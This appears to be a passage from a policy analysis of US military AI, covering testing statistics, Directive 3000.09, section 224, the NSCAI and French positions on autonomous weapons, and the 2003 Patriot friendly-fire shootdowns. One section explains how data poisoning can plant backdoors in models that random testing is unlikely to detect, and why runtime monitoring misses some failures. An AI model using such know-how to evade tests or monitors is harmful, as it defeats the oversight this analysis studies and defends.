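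The board suggested practicing on logistics because the results are easy to grade, and hoped to apply the lessons to harder cases. When a unit orders spare parts, several delivery plans may be acceptable, but testers can measure how well each one meets the deadline and fills the containers, and experienced supply staff can quickly judge the result. It is not clear how many of the lessons would carry over. For an aircraft that selects its own targets, testers have no quick, agreed measure of performance, and they cannot reverse a strike by restoring an earlier version of the software.

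The Defense Science Board recommended testing systems that lose contact with their operators by simulating thousands of situations, measuring performance statistically, and then running live tests at the extremes to check that the simulation matched reality. Some of its other proposals would limit damage rather than predict it. A robot could try out each command in an onboard simulator of itself and execute only those whose results met a set of rules. A learning system could come with a record of its training, like a soldier's service history. The board also warned that an enemy could "mis-train" a system that learns in the field if it presented the system with misleading situations.

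### How many trials are enough

The cost of statistical testing is easy to work out. Let p be the probability that a system fails in any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent, so that one result does not affect another. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want 95 percent confidence look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

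(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its probability of failure, p, is below a certain bound. For small p that bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below about | Time needed at 20 trials a day |
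|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 15 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 years |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 41 years |

In practice, the tests in the lower rows of the table can only be done in simulation, so the results are only as good as the simulator. Even one failure in 10,000 may be too many, because at that rate a system that classifies 1,000 objects a day would make a mistake about every ten days.

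A large set of test images may amount to far fewer independent trials. If testers film 1,000 flights and take 30 frames from each, they have 30,000 pictures, but the frames from one flight share the same weather, terrain and target. For most purposes this is closer to 1,000 trials, which supports a limit no tighter than 3 failures in 1,000.

Retraining the model undermines the result because the 30,000 trials tested the earlier version. The two versions may behave the same in every ordinary case and differ in the rare ones, which are the reason for running so many trials. If engineers retrain the model every month, testers need about 1,000 new failure-free trials a day. They can replay the old trials in a simulator, but once developers have corrected the failures found in those trials, a failure-free replay mostly confirms the corrections.

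An enemy who changes tactics undermines the test result even if the model stays the same, because the 3/n rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the system will meet. If a certain paint pattern always hides a truck from the classifier, and one truck in 100,000 carries it by chance, testers who run 30,000 random trials have a 74 percent chance of never seeing it. If the enemy then discovers the pattern and paints it on every truck, the failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 100 percent. Parnas made a similar argument about missile decoys in 1985, but the programmers he had in mind could at least have listed their assumptions about targets.

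### Justified confidence

*Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of the NSCAI's 2021 final report, says agencies should develop and field AI with "justified confidence", a more modest goal than proof. The commissioners took the term from an international engineering standard, under which people need stronger grounds for confidence the more they depend on a system. A program that guides an interceptor would thus need much stronger evidence than one that sorts office mail. The commissioners let the people in charge of using a system decide how much confidence is enough.

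The chapter grew out of the NSCAI's longer *Key Considerations*, first published in July 2020. The commissioners wrote that the testing used for older systems could not provide enough assurance and that AI needed "an entirely new type" of testing. They wanted the Pentagon to test continuously and build better test ranges, including virtual ones, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to supply common measures. Engineers were to design the whole system to limit the harm from any one failure, have components check the data they receive and pass on, and monitor the system while it runs. Developers were to document how they had tested a model and what retesting and retraining it needed before anyone used it in a new setting. The commission also recommended that agencies appoint senior officials for responsible AI, conduct audits and give staff a way to report concerns.

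The rule on new settings directly addresses the problem of untested conditions. Monitoring is less certain to help, because it can flag only what somebody has defined as abnormal, and a network that wrongly identifies a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence shows little that a monitor would flag. The NSCAI itself cautioned that monitoring equipment could create new opportunities for espionage and tampering.

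Other advisers also took up the term "justified confidence." The National Academies' board on Army research held a three-day workshop on it in September 2022, according to the Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023).

### The Air Force study

The Department of the Air Force asked the National Academies to examine how it tested AI under operational conditions. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) reported that the department had no settled testing process and had not yet bought modern AI through any of its major acquisition programs. Its AI work consisted of research projects, prototypes and upgrades, and each team had improvised its own tests. Most of the projects the National Academies committee reviewed followed sound commercial practice, but their methods were inconsistent and would not work on a larger scale. The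 committee endorsed the call by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence for continuous testing, and concluded that the Air Force could not successfully adopt AI without testing it much better.

The committee found that testers often do not know what to test a model against, a persistent problem that money alone would not solve. Testers compare a system with its requirements, but a model gives statistical answers that may change as it takes in more data. The committee drew many of its lessons from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. Maven's engineers had to retrain their models when conditions changed unexpectedly.

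An attacker who tampers with training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. The National Academies committee also warned that the best available tests may not detect some backdoors until the trigger appears. As a rough illustration, if the trigger is one particular arrangement of 32 black or white pixels, there are about 4.3 billion possible arrangements. A test of 30,000 random ones has about seven chances in a million of including the right one.

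The committee found that defenses trained against known attacks do not work against new ones, and that making a model more robust often lowers its ordinary performance. It also offered some reassurance, because existing research mostly assumed attackers with unimpeded access to the model, which the Air Force's normal security should prevent. That security should help against attacks like the one on the panda picture, which required calculations on the network itself, but it helps less against backdoors, because an attacker can plant one in the training data before the Air Force receives the model.

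The committee recommended independent red teams, instruments to track performance in service, and research on the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. It also recommended giving a general or senior civilian authority over AI testing throughout the department. That official could replace the improvised procedures with common ones, but could not require a test for backdoors, because nobody knows how to test for them.

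### Large models and the restricted briefing

Large language models, which generate text, are even harder to grade. The 2023 committee noted that they "hallucinate", meaning their output may be nonsensical or inconsistent with what the user supplied, and that nobody had measures for how large models affect the tasks people use them for. A tester can check whether a delivery plan meets its deadline, but to find one invented sentence in a model's summary of forty intelligence reports, the tester may have to read all forty.

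The Defense Science Board covered such models in a restricted briefing of February 2025, *Balancing Security, Reliability, and Technological Advantage in Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The briefing is probably sensitive but not secret, because reading it requires a government-issued access card, whereas secret items on the board's list require a classified network. Its title presents reliability as something to balance against technological advantage, whereas JASON had treated it as a condition for using the technology at all. The difference may reflect a change in the advisers' thinking or only the choice of a title. The board did not restrict access to two of its 2024 products on testing.

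In the same month, the Pentagon's developmental testing office completed its own guidance, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which states that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Its reasons closely resemble JASON's: unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, opacity, very large numbers of parameters, and dependence on training data. It adds that developers change these systems so quickly that testing one version reveals little about the next. The guidebook advises testers to join a project at the start, insist on testable requirements, and supplement physical trials with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about what software can do. It describes expert systems and other rule-based AI, the kind of programs that had worried advisers in 1984, as "just software".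 It leaves generative AI to a later edition.

In 2025, researchers outside the government were still asking for basic tools. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged the Pentagon to give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools and to share case studies, so that each program would not have to invent its own methods (CNAS 2025). Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), of the engineering firm Synoptix, wrote in December that developers of high-stakes autonomous systems struggle to plan for every operational case, and that poor understanding of how AI fails keeps them from identifying risks early.

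In March 2026 the New Lines Institute (2026) called for new measures for models that act on their own in changing circumstances, which may include AI agents. It also proposed spending $80 million to $100 million over five years on an institute for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. JASON had recommended hybrid designs for similar reasons in 2017.

### Failures that sampling misses

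From 2016 to 2023 the panels assumed that testing could give officials the evidence they needed if it was continuous, better funded and better organized. This is reasonable for many uses, such as a model that sorts maintenance records. Conditions change slowly, a mistake does little harm, and staff can check a sample of the model's work every week. These checks give better evidence than any test done before the model is put into use.

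The assumption is much weaker for failures that random trials are unlikely to reveal, such as backdoors or weaknesses that an enemy searches for. More trials help with rare accidents, though they add to the cost of testing. They do little against an enemy who needs to find only one failure and can then repeat it.

The Defense Science Board countered that people also learn, and that the military trusts them without testing them exhaustively. The board suggested starting from the way the services qualify people. No pilot flies 30,000 test missions, so it would be unfair to demand complete testing only of machines. But examiners know from long experience how people fail. A pilot who can recognize a hospital will not take it for a bunker because a few pixels have changed. Pilots also make mistakes independently, while a thousand copies of one model share every flaw. Shared errors similarly weakened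 the Eastport group's case for testing battle groups one at a time.

The stronger part of the advice, which does not depend on sampling, is to use supervising software and built-in rules. These can stop a drone from leaving an assigned area whatever its network computes, and engineers can check such a rule directly. This works when somebody can state the limit in advance. Nobody can write a simple rule for recognizing a hospital, which is why engineers use a network for that task. For such judgments, officials can learn how a model performs under conditions like those of the test, but they must decide whether to field it without knowing how it will behave elsewhere. The NSCAI asked how much confidence is enough, and one possible answer is more than any available test can provide. The panels put far more work into getting AI ready for use than into identifying the uses for which no available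 test is sufficient.

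## Autonomy and human authority over the use of force

Even when a weapon passes every test, the question of who decides to fire it remains. Congress addressed that question in a 1987 rule for one kind of missile defense. In 2012 the Pentagon wrote a much more loosely worded rule for most other weapons, and the NSCAI later defended that approach against calls for a ban.

### An "affirmative human decision"

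The missile defense that Perry and Adams described in 1984 would have fought without human intervention once enabled. Congress limited such designs in section 224 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987), which bars federal agencies from planning, funding or otherwise supporting a command system that would let certain defenses start directing lethal fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority".

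The word "affirmative" rules out a system that fires unless somebody objects in time. But Congress required only a decision to "initiate" fire, so a single order could arguably release hundreds of interceptors and leave the choice of targets to software. Congress also did not say which officer has enough authority to make that decision.

The rule covers only the first minutes of a missile's flight: the boost phase, when the rocket engines burn, and the post-boost phase, when the missile releases its warheads and decoys. It does not apply to defenses that attack warheads later, such as the interceptors in Alaska.

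Section 224 is probably still law. A government compilation from February 2025 prints it in full and marks another section of the same act as repealed. The US Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* has only a summary, written in the past tense (Congress "prohibited" such systems). The editors summarize many old provisions this way, so the past tense is not good evidence that the rule has expired. They generally cite a repeal when there is one, and they cite none here, although Congress repealed several outdated missile-defense provisions in December 2024. A newer copy of the same notes, in the US Code's *Weapon systems for which procurement funding requested in budget*, includes changes from December 2025 and also cites no repeal.

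For decades, section 224 had little to apply to, because the United States fielded no weapons that attack missiles in the boost and post-boost phases. That may change with Golden Dome, a planned missile shield with interceptors in orbit. Its program manager, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with more automation as a threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the program and expect that nobody will have time to decide on each shot. A single human order to open fire might still satisfy section 224, but a wartime setting in which software opens fire by itself would not, at least against missiles in those two phases.

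### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have long used numbered scales to describe how work is divided between people and computers. The best-known scale has ten levels. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised it in 1978, and Sheridan revised it with two other colleagues in 2000.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
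| 4 | Suggests one course of action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

On this scale, section 224 in effect forbids anything above level 5 for the decision to open fire.

Numbered scales of autonomy appeal to officials because a single number can go into a contract. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of these scales and recommended that the department abandon the scales. Within the same minute, a surveillance drone might hold its altitude without consulting anyone (level 10), propose a new route and wait for approval (level 5), and leave the crew to choose what to photograph (level 1). Designers ordered to raise the drone to level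 7 would not know which of these functions to change. The levels can also give the false impression that they measure a machine's intelligence.

The task force mainly objected that the scales focused attention on the computer rather than on how people and computers work together. Program managers had treated higher levels as goals and ended up with machines that performed particular functions well but handled unexpected situations poorly.

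In place of the scales, the task force proposed that designers examine each system in three ways:

- **By rank.** An operator controls a vehicle and its sensors, a team leader plans and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the whole situation. For each of their tasks, designers decide whether a person, a computer or both should do it.
- **By phase of the mission.** The division of work can change between launch, the main task and the return, or when the weather worsens or a new target appears.
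- **By trade-off.** Designers state what they are giving up. The task force listed five pairs of competing aims: optimal performance and resilience, efficiency and thoroughness, central and distributed control, local and global views, and short-term and long-term goals.

Patrol-planning software illustrates the trade-off between optimal performance and resilience. On a normal day, it will find a more fuel-efficient route for 20 drones than a human planner would. But if three drones fail and the wind changes, a plan with no spare fuel may become unworkable, and the crews may take longer to repair it than they would have taken to make a looser plan themselves. The task force wrote that when designers make this trade-off without noticing, the results include higher staffing costs, avoidable civilian damage and failures that investigators blame on "human error". It linked poorly designed automation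 to deaths from friendly fire, and cited research on the Patriot missile.

This was good engineering advice, and the Pentagon adopted at least its vocabulary. Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, presented the board's definition of autonomy and its three-part framework to industry. But the framework does not reserve any task for people. The task force wrote that a person, a computer, or both together could perform each function, and it gave choosing whom to attack no special status. The Pentagon had asked how to use autonomy "more aggressively", and the task force treated public fears mainly as an obstacle to adoption.

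### A mine, a missile and a swarm

To calm those fears, the task force stated that all autonomous systems are "supervised by human operators at some level". In slides about the report, the Defense Science Board called it a misperception that autonomy means independent thought and action. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* repeated the assurance and joked that the board was not calling for Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

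The claim fits land mines poorly. The board defined autonomy as a capability that makes an action automatic, or self-governing within programmed limits, and a mine explodes automatically when someone steps on it. A soldier decides where to bury the mine, but nobody watches it after that, and it will explode whether an enemy soldier steps on it the next day or a child does ten years later.

A homing missile is a better case for the board, because a person picks a particular target shortly before the attack. But the target can still move before the missile arrives. Suppose a crew fires at a warship that can travel at 30 knots, and the missile takes ten minutes to arrive. By then the ship could be anywhere within about 9 kilometers of its last known position, an area of roughly 270 square kilometers. If an hour passes between the sighting and the missile's arrival, the area is 36 times as large,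 about 9,700 square kilometers, and much more likely to contain a civilian ship such as a ferry. The crew makes the same judgment in both cases, but after an hour that judgment does much less to determine what the missile will hit.

Suppose a commander sends 40 armed drones to destroy mobile radars within two hours in an area 20 kilometers square, and jamming cuts the radio link soon after launch. The drones divide up the area and select targets from the radars they find, one of which is in a hospital courtyard. The commander decided on the type of target, the place and the time, but nobody decided to attack that radar, and without the radio link nobody can call the attack off.

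The claim that people "supervise" all three weapons is true only if supervision includes decisions made beforehand. In that sense people supervise every machine they switch on, so the claim offers no reassurance. If supervision means that somebody is watching and can step in, the claim is false for the mine and the swarm, and for most homing missiles after launch. The task force was more accurate in the second half of the same sentence, where it wrote that the software embodies limits on what people have delegated to the computer.

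The task force also described a way to restore supervision, automatic return to base after a loss of communications, and listed it among the proven functions that the services underused. A swarm with that function would never attack while out of contact. But an enemy could defeat it with a jammer, which is the main reason commanders might want a swarm that continues its mission without communications.

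### Directive 3000.09

On November 21, 2012, four months after the date of the board's report, the Department of Defense issued its first policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted it and later annotated the revised version for the Center for a New American Security (Scharre 2023).

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected.

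Whether a weapon counts as autonomous therefore depends on whether a person or the machine selects the targets. A sophisticated drone that flies itself for a day but waits for a person to pick each target is semi-autonomous, while a simple gun that shoots by itself at any incoming rocket is autonomous. This distinction avoids the board's objection that scales confuse autonomy with intelligence. It does not fully avoid the objection that a system can be at several levels in one mission, since an air-defense battery can let the crew choose targets in one setting and the computer choose them in another.

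The swarm in the example is an autonomous weapon under these definitions. The homing missile is semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that make the missile's seeker likely to find only the chosen ship. The directive does not cover mines, which are the clearest exception to the board's claim.

The directive bans no category of weapon. The Defense Science Board noted in its 2016 study that there are "no proscriptions for the development of lethal autonomous weapon systems", only a more rigorous review (quoted in C4ISRNET, 2016). Senior officials conduct that review twice, before formal development begins and again before fielding. Under the current version, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition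 must also approve fielding. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that tests under realistic conditions support the weapon's use, and that lawyers have examined it.

Many weapons do not need this approval. Semi-autonomous ones are exempt, and so are automatic defenses that protect bases and crewed ships or vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they do not target people. The exemptions give program managers a reason to classify a weapon as semi-autonomous, and the directive leaves them some room to do so because it does not set a maximum size for a specific group of targets. "The tanks in this valley" is less clearly such a group than "the four tanks by the bridge".

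The Department of Defense reissued the policy as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An official described the revision as "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Emmons (2023) noted in *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive* that the department had added its ethical principles for AI to the policy, exempted some automatic defenses of uncrewed vehicles from senior review, and set up a working group on autonomous weapons. The policy still binds only the Defense Department, and the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it does not cover law enforcement, border control, or the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

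The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Since December 2025, the US Code's *10 USC 130g* (2025) has required the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days after granting it, giving the reason, the expected duration and a description of the weapon. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

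The directive's central requirement is that engineers design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". A drone that attacks radars would fail to meet this requirement if its commander could not limit where, when and at what it fired.

The wording requires that people be able to exercise judgment. A separate rule covers whether they do so in a particular case. Under that rule, those who authorize or operate the weapons must act with "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, according to a Department of Defense summary. The phrase also does not specify what people must judge, since "the use of force" could mean each shot, a two-hour mission or a whole campaign. The US government told United Nations talks on such weapons in 2018 that no fixed level of judgment suits every situation, and that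 judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. The commander of the swarm might therefore meet the standard if the reviewers accept that choosing the target type, area and time limit was enough judgment.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping the phrase without clarifying it. That criticism is fair, but stricter wording would have drawbacks. If a person had to approve every shot, navies would have to give up the automatic guns that have defended ships since the 1980s against missiles that may leave a crew only seconds to react. A person can also approve shots while exercising very little judgment. An operator who must approve 200 targets an hour has 18 seconds for each and may simply press the button. Such a system would still have a "human in the loop", a phrase that many people wrongly believe is in the directive.

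The standard's weakness is that it sets no minimum. An investigator applying the 1987 rule could ask a yes-or-no question: whether somebody gave an order to fire. Under the directive, the investigator would instead have to ask whether the judgment was appropriate, which the officials who approved the weapon have already decided. The Pentagon could have set a minimum and still kept its flexibility, for instance by requiring the person who authorizes an attack to know roughly how many targets the weapon may hit and what civilian activity to expect nearby.

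### The NSCAI's case against a ban

The NSCAI opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons in its final report of March 2021, when dozens of governments and a coalition of campaign groups wanted a treaty against them. The commission's vice chairman, Robert Work, had been deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, an office that can waive the directive's review. The commission's argument against a ban has five premises, some stronger than others.

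The advisers first claimed that autonomous weapons can comply with the law of war if a person authorizes their use and engineers have designed and tested them properly. Automatic ship defenses, which have operated for decades, support this claim, but they mostly shoot at missiles over open water. On land, attackers must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and both can change by the minute. For example, a commander who launched a swarm at a radar two hours ago cannot take account of a bus that has just stopped beside it.

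The commissioners also held that the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure that it fields safe weapons and uses them lawfully. The NSCAI's own criticism of older testing methods is evidence against this, as is the National Academies' finding two years later that the Air Force had no settled process for testing AI. The procedures may be better than those of other countries, as the commissioners believed, but that doesn't show they can ensure safety and lawful use.

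Another premise was that a treaty would have to define autonomous weapons in a way that covers the ones people fear without also banning ones that armies have used for years. This is difficult if the ban covers everything that meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, but governments could choose a narrower ban. In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the others.

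The commissioners' best argument against a treaty banning autonomous weapons is that compliance would be hard to verify. The difference between a legal drone and a banned one might be a software update, which an inspector counting drones would not see. Supporters of a treaty reply that governments banned biological weapons in 1972 without any inspections, and that the ban made such weapons shameful. But the Soviet Union signed that treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons program, so the example supports the NSCAI's position at least as much as its critics'. The commissioners did not think the problem was permanent, and recommended research on ways to verify future agreements.

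Finally, the commissioners expected Russia and China to ignore a ban, which would restrain only countries that keep their promises. How much this matters depends on how much a country would gain by cheating. A one-sided ban would be dangerous if autonomous weapons are decisive. But if they are only slightly better than weapons whose targets a person selects, the United States could give them up and lose little, and a treaty might still limit sales to smaller states and armed groups. The commissioners did not measure the advantage, and in 2021 nobody had good data on it.

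Together, the premises make a strong case against a treaty that bans all autonomous weapons and relies on inspection, but a much weaker case against a ban on weapons that select people as targets. The commissioners did favor one firm limit, a public commitment that only people would authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

### The French opinion

In April 2021, weeks after the NSCAI reported, France's Defense Ethics Committee issued an opinion that seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons and accepted partly autonomous ones under certain conditions. The minister of the armed forces had set up this advisory body of civilian and military members in 2020.

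Unlike the NSCAI, which reasoned from competition and compliance, the committee started from command. It defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that could change its own rules of operation, including those for attacking targets, and act without any assessment of the situation by the military command. The committee found that such a weapon would break the chain of command and conflict with the law of war and with the French constitution, under which the elected government controls the armed forces. A partly autonomous weapon may carry out some critical functions by itself, but only within limits on targets, area and time that commanders have set, and it must not change those limits without human approval.

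The United States and France disagree less than it appears because they use the word "autonomous" differently. The United States classes a ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself as an autonomous weapon, while France classes it as partly autonomous. Both countries could accept the swarm as long as it stays within its two-hour limit and 20-kilometer square. The French committee prohibited machines that rewrite their own orders, which generals seem unlikely to want.

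The French and US positions still differ in principle, because the French committee named something that commanders may never delegate, while the US directive allows any weapon that senior officials approve. The French limit could become more important with machine learning. If a system keeps adjusting in the field, its targeting rules may change in practice without anyone rewriting them. Under the committee's conditions, a person would have to approve that change, while US reviewers might treat it as a reason to retest the system.

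### Whether the definitions still fit

The Pentagon's definitions assume that somebody selects a target and that an observer could tell who did. This is less clear when AI recommends targets. Suppose a program analyzes drone video and lists 80 vehicles as enemy launchers, and an officer approves the list in ten minutes, or seven and a half seconds per vehicle. The missiles then fired at those vehicles are semi-autonomous because a person selected their targets, so they need no senior review. The program is not itself a weapon, so the directive may not apply to it. Yet the program made most of the judgments an officer would have made in 2012.

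Two bills before the Senate in 2026 take different approaches to defining and governing these weapons. One of them, S. 4697, defines a semi-autonomous weapon almost as the Pentagon does, as one that engages only targets that a human operator has "previously selected". The bill would put this definition into law, so officials could no longer change it by revising a directive. It would not settle how much thought an operator must give a target for it to count as selected.

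S. 4682, the other bill in the US Congress, would require a weapon to give operators enough information about its status and "decision logic" to understand and control it, and to keep records of target data and human actions for later review. These rules would better fit the case of the officer with the list, because the records would show the seven and a half seconds. They may be hard to meet with neural networks, because engineers often cannot explain why a network produces a given output. The bill also calls for manual control when an enemy jams or deceives the system, but only "when appropriate given system design". The Senate's draft defense bill for fiscal 2027 has its own rules.

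A Golden Dome interceptor that chooses among missiles after one general order would be an autonomous weapon under the directive. The exemption for automatic defenses was written with ships and bases in mind, and it does not clearly cover a shield over a whole country. Pentagon officials could put the interceptors through senior review, argue that an operator's general order counts as selecting a specific group of targets, or grant a waiver and notify Congress within 30 days.

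## Trust between operators and automated systems

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its performance in the situation justifies. People over-rely on a machine when they accept its output in conditions where it performs badly, and they under-rely on it when they refuse to use it even though it would do the job better than they can. An officer who approves a list of 80 targets in ten minutes, for example, is mostly relying on the program that drew it up, and whether that is a mistake depends on how well the program performs that day.

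Suppose a program identifies vehicles correctly 95 percent of the time in clear weather and 60 percent in fog, while an analyst working by eye is right 80 percent of the time in clear weather and 70 percent in fog. The analyst should use the program on clear days and ignore it on foggy ones. An analyst who always accepts its answers loses ten percentage points of accuracy in fog, and one who stops using it after a week of errors in fog loses 15 points on every clear day afterward. A general order to trust the program more, or less, would correct one of these mistakes and make the other worse.

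### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a mobile Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which is level 6 on Sheridan's scale. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defense against nuclear missiles that was designed to intercept them at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, recalled that when the Army first fielded the system in 1984, the guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

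Ballistic missiles changed that practice because they arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. Crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and by Hawley's account the Army's pride in the results led to "unwarranted trust" in that mode. He urged caution in 1992, but his warning had no effect.

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the Patriot's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Defense Science Board's *DSB Newsletter* (2005) records that the Pentagon asked the board to assess Patriot's performance in the war, including doctrine and training, and to understand the causes of every friendly-fire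 incident. The task force for this assessment included Robert Everett, who in 1984 had called it dangerous to expect AI to solve problems that people did not understand.

In the public summary of its classified report, the Defense Science Board (2005) called Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success". Batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. The friendly-fire incidents generally involved long chains of failures, and the task force often lacked the data to establish exact causes. It did identify three shortfalls:

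- The equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones by exchanging coded radio signals "performed very poorly". It had done so in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Batteries knew little about what other radars could see. Officials tended to assume that Patriots, radar planes and Navy ships shared their data, but the communication links and software for this did not exist. A battery could be "very much alone".
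- Patriot's way of operating did not suit the war. It was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This design made sense for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly.

In Hawley's account, these problems combined in the downing of the F-18. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted to double-check targets before firing, so they kept the launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries told them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires by itself, and the first available launcher fired. An Army board of inquiry later recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this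 unfair, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the identification equipment, connecting the air-defense systems and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also wanted Patriot operators to have more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. SpaceNews summarized the finding as too much autonomy. That summary is fair but incomplete, because an operator adds little safety without information that the computer lacks. A crew with faulty identification equipment and no link to other radars would often have approved the same shots after a delay.

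### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The task force counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy missiles in 30 days. It gave the ratio as 4,000 to 1, though its counts work out to about 4,600 to 1. When enemy missiles are this rare, even a very small error rate makes a large share of alarms false.

Suppose the system recognizes every enemy missile but mistakes a small fraction, e, of friendly flights for enemies. It will then produce 41,000 × e false alarms and nine real ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

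9 / (9 + 41,000 × e)

| Friendly flights misidentified | False alarms | Real alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 82% |

Even if a system correctly identifies 99.9 percent of friendly flights, more than four out of five of its alarms would be false. The last row matches the two aircraft that Patriots shot down and leaves out any misidentifications that crews caught in time.

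The error rate for a single radar observation must have been much lower still. The Defense Science Board pointed out that with 60 batteries in the field, Patriots may have had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft. If every flight had passed every battery once, there would have been 2.46 million chances, and an error rate of one in a million would have been enough to cause two or three mistakes.

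Suppose the same software, with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, faces 500 enemy missiles while 500 friendly aircraft are flying. It will produce 500 real alarms and an average of 0.5 false ones. A crew in that war should fire at almost every alarm, whereas in Iraq most such alarms would have been false. Crews therefore need to know the ratio of friends to enemies around them more than anything else, and training them to trust "the software" leaves this out.

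Distrust also carries risks. In the row with 41 false alarms, a crew that approves every shot fires at 41 friendly aircraft and all nine missiles. A crew that refuses every shot spares the aircraft but lets all nine missiles through. A crew that catches 90 percent of the false alarms but wrongly dismisses 10 percent of the real ones fires at about four friendly aircraft and lets one missile through. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on the warhead, and in 2003 the coalition feared chemical weapons.

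### Distrust as an obstacle

In its 2012 study of autonomy, the Defense Science Board was more concerned about too little trust. The task force's chairs listed operators' lack of trust among the barriers to wider use of autonomous systems, along with rushed deployments and poor training. They asked for training techniques that "explicitly build trust in autonomous systems".

One reason was staffing. The task force reported that a single drone patrol often needed 170 people to support it. It expected that if the services trusted automation, they would not need people to fly routine parts of a mission or stand by as backups. It also estimated that automatic takeoff and landing could cut the cost of operating Predator drones by 30 percent. If a computer lands drones at least as well as a pilot, refusing to let it land them is under-reliance, and the board was right to object.

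However, its remedy resembles the training that the 2005 task force had criticized, which built Patriot operators' trust in the system. If a course raises trust regardless of how well a system performs, it will help when the system works well but cause accidents when it doesn't.

In its technical chapter, the 2012 task force listed both "over-trust" and mistrust as warning signs. It also described the out-of-the-loop problem, in which an operator who is busy with something else must suddenly find and correct a fault. It said operators respond worse when the other task is more absorbing.

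It used this problem to challenge a popular argument for having one person run many drones. Supporters compared the drone operator to an air traffic controller, who safely handles many planes at once. But when an airliner gets into trouble, its pilot deals with it, not the controller. A drone has no pilot on board, so its operator must switch from watching dots on a screen to flying a damaged aircraft. A DARPA program had shown one person controlling four aircraft when everything worked, but had not explored serious failures.

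The report contained good warnings about over-reliance, but the memos at the front, which busy officials are most likely to read, mention only a lack of trust. The change from 2005 may reflect the sponsors' questions as much as the advisers' opinions, since the Patriot task force had to explain why people died, while the 2012 task force had to find ways to use autonomy more.

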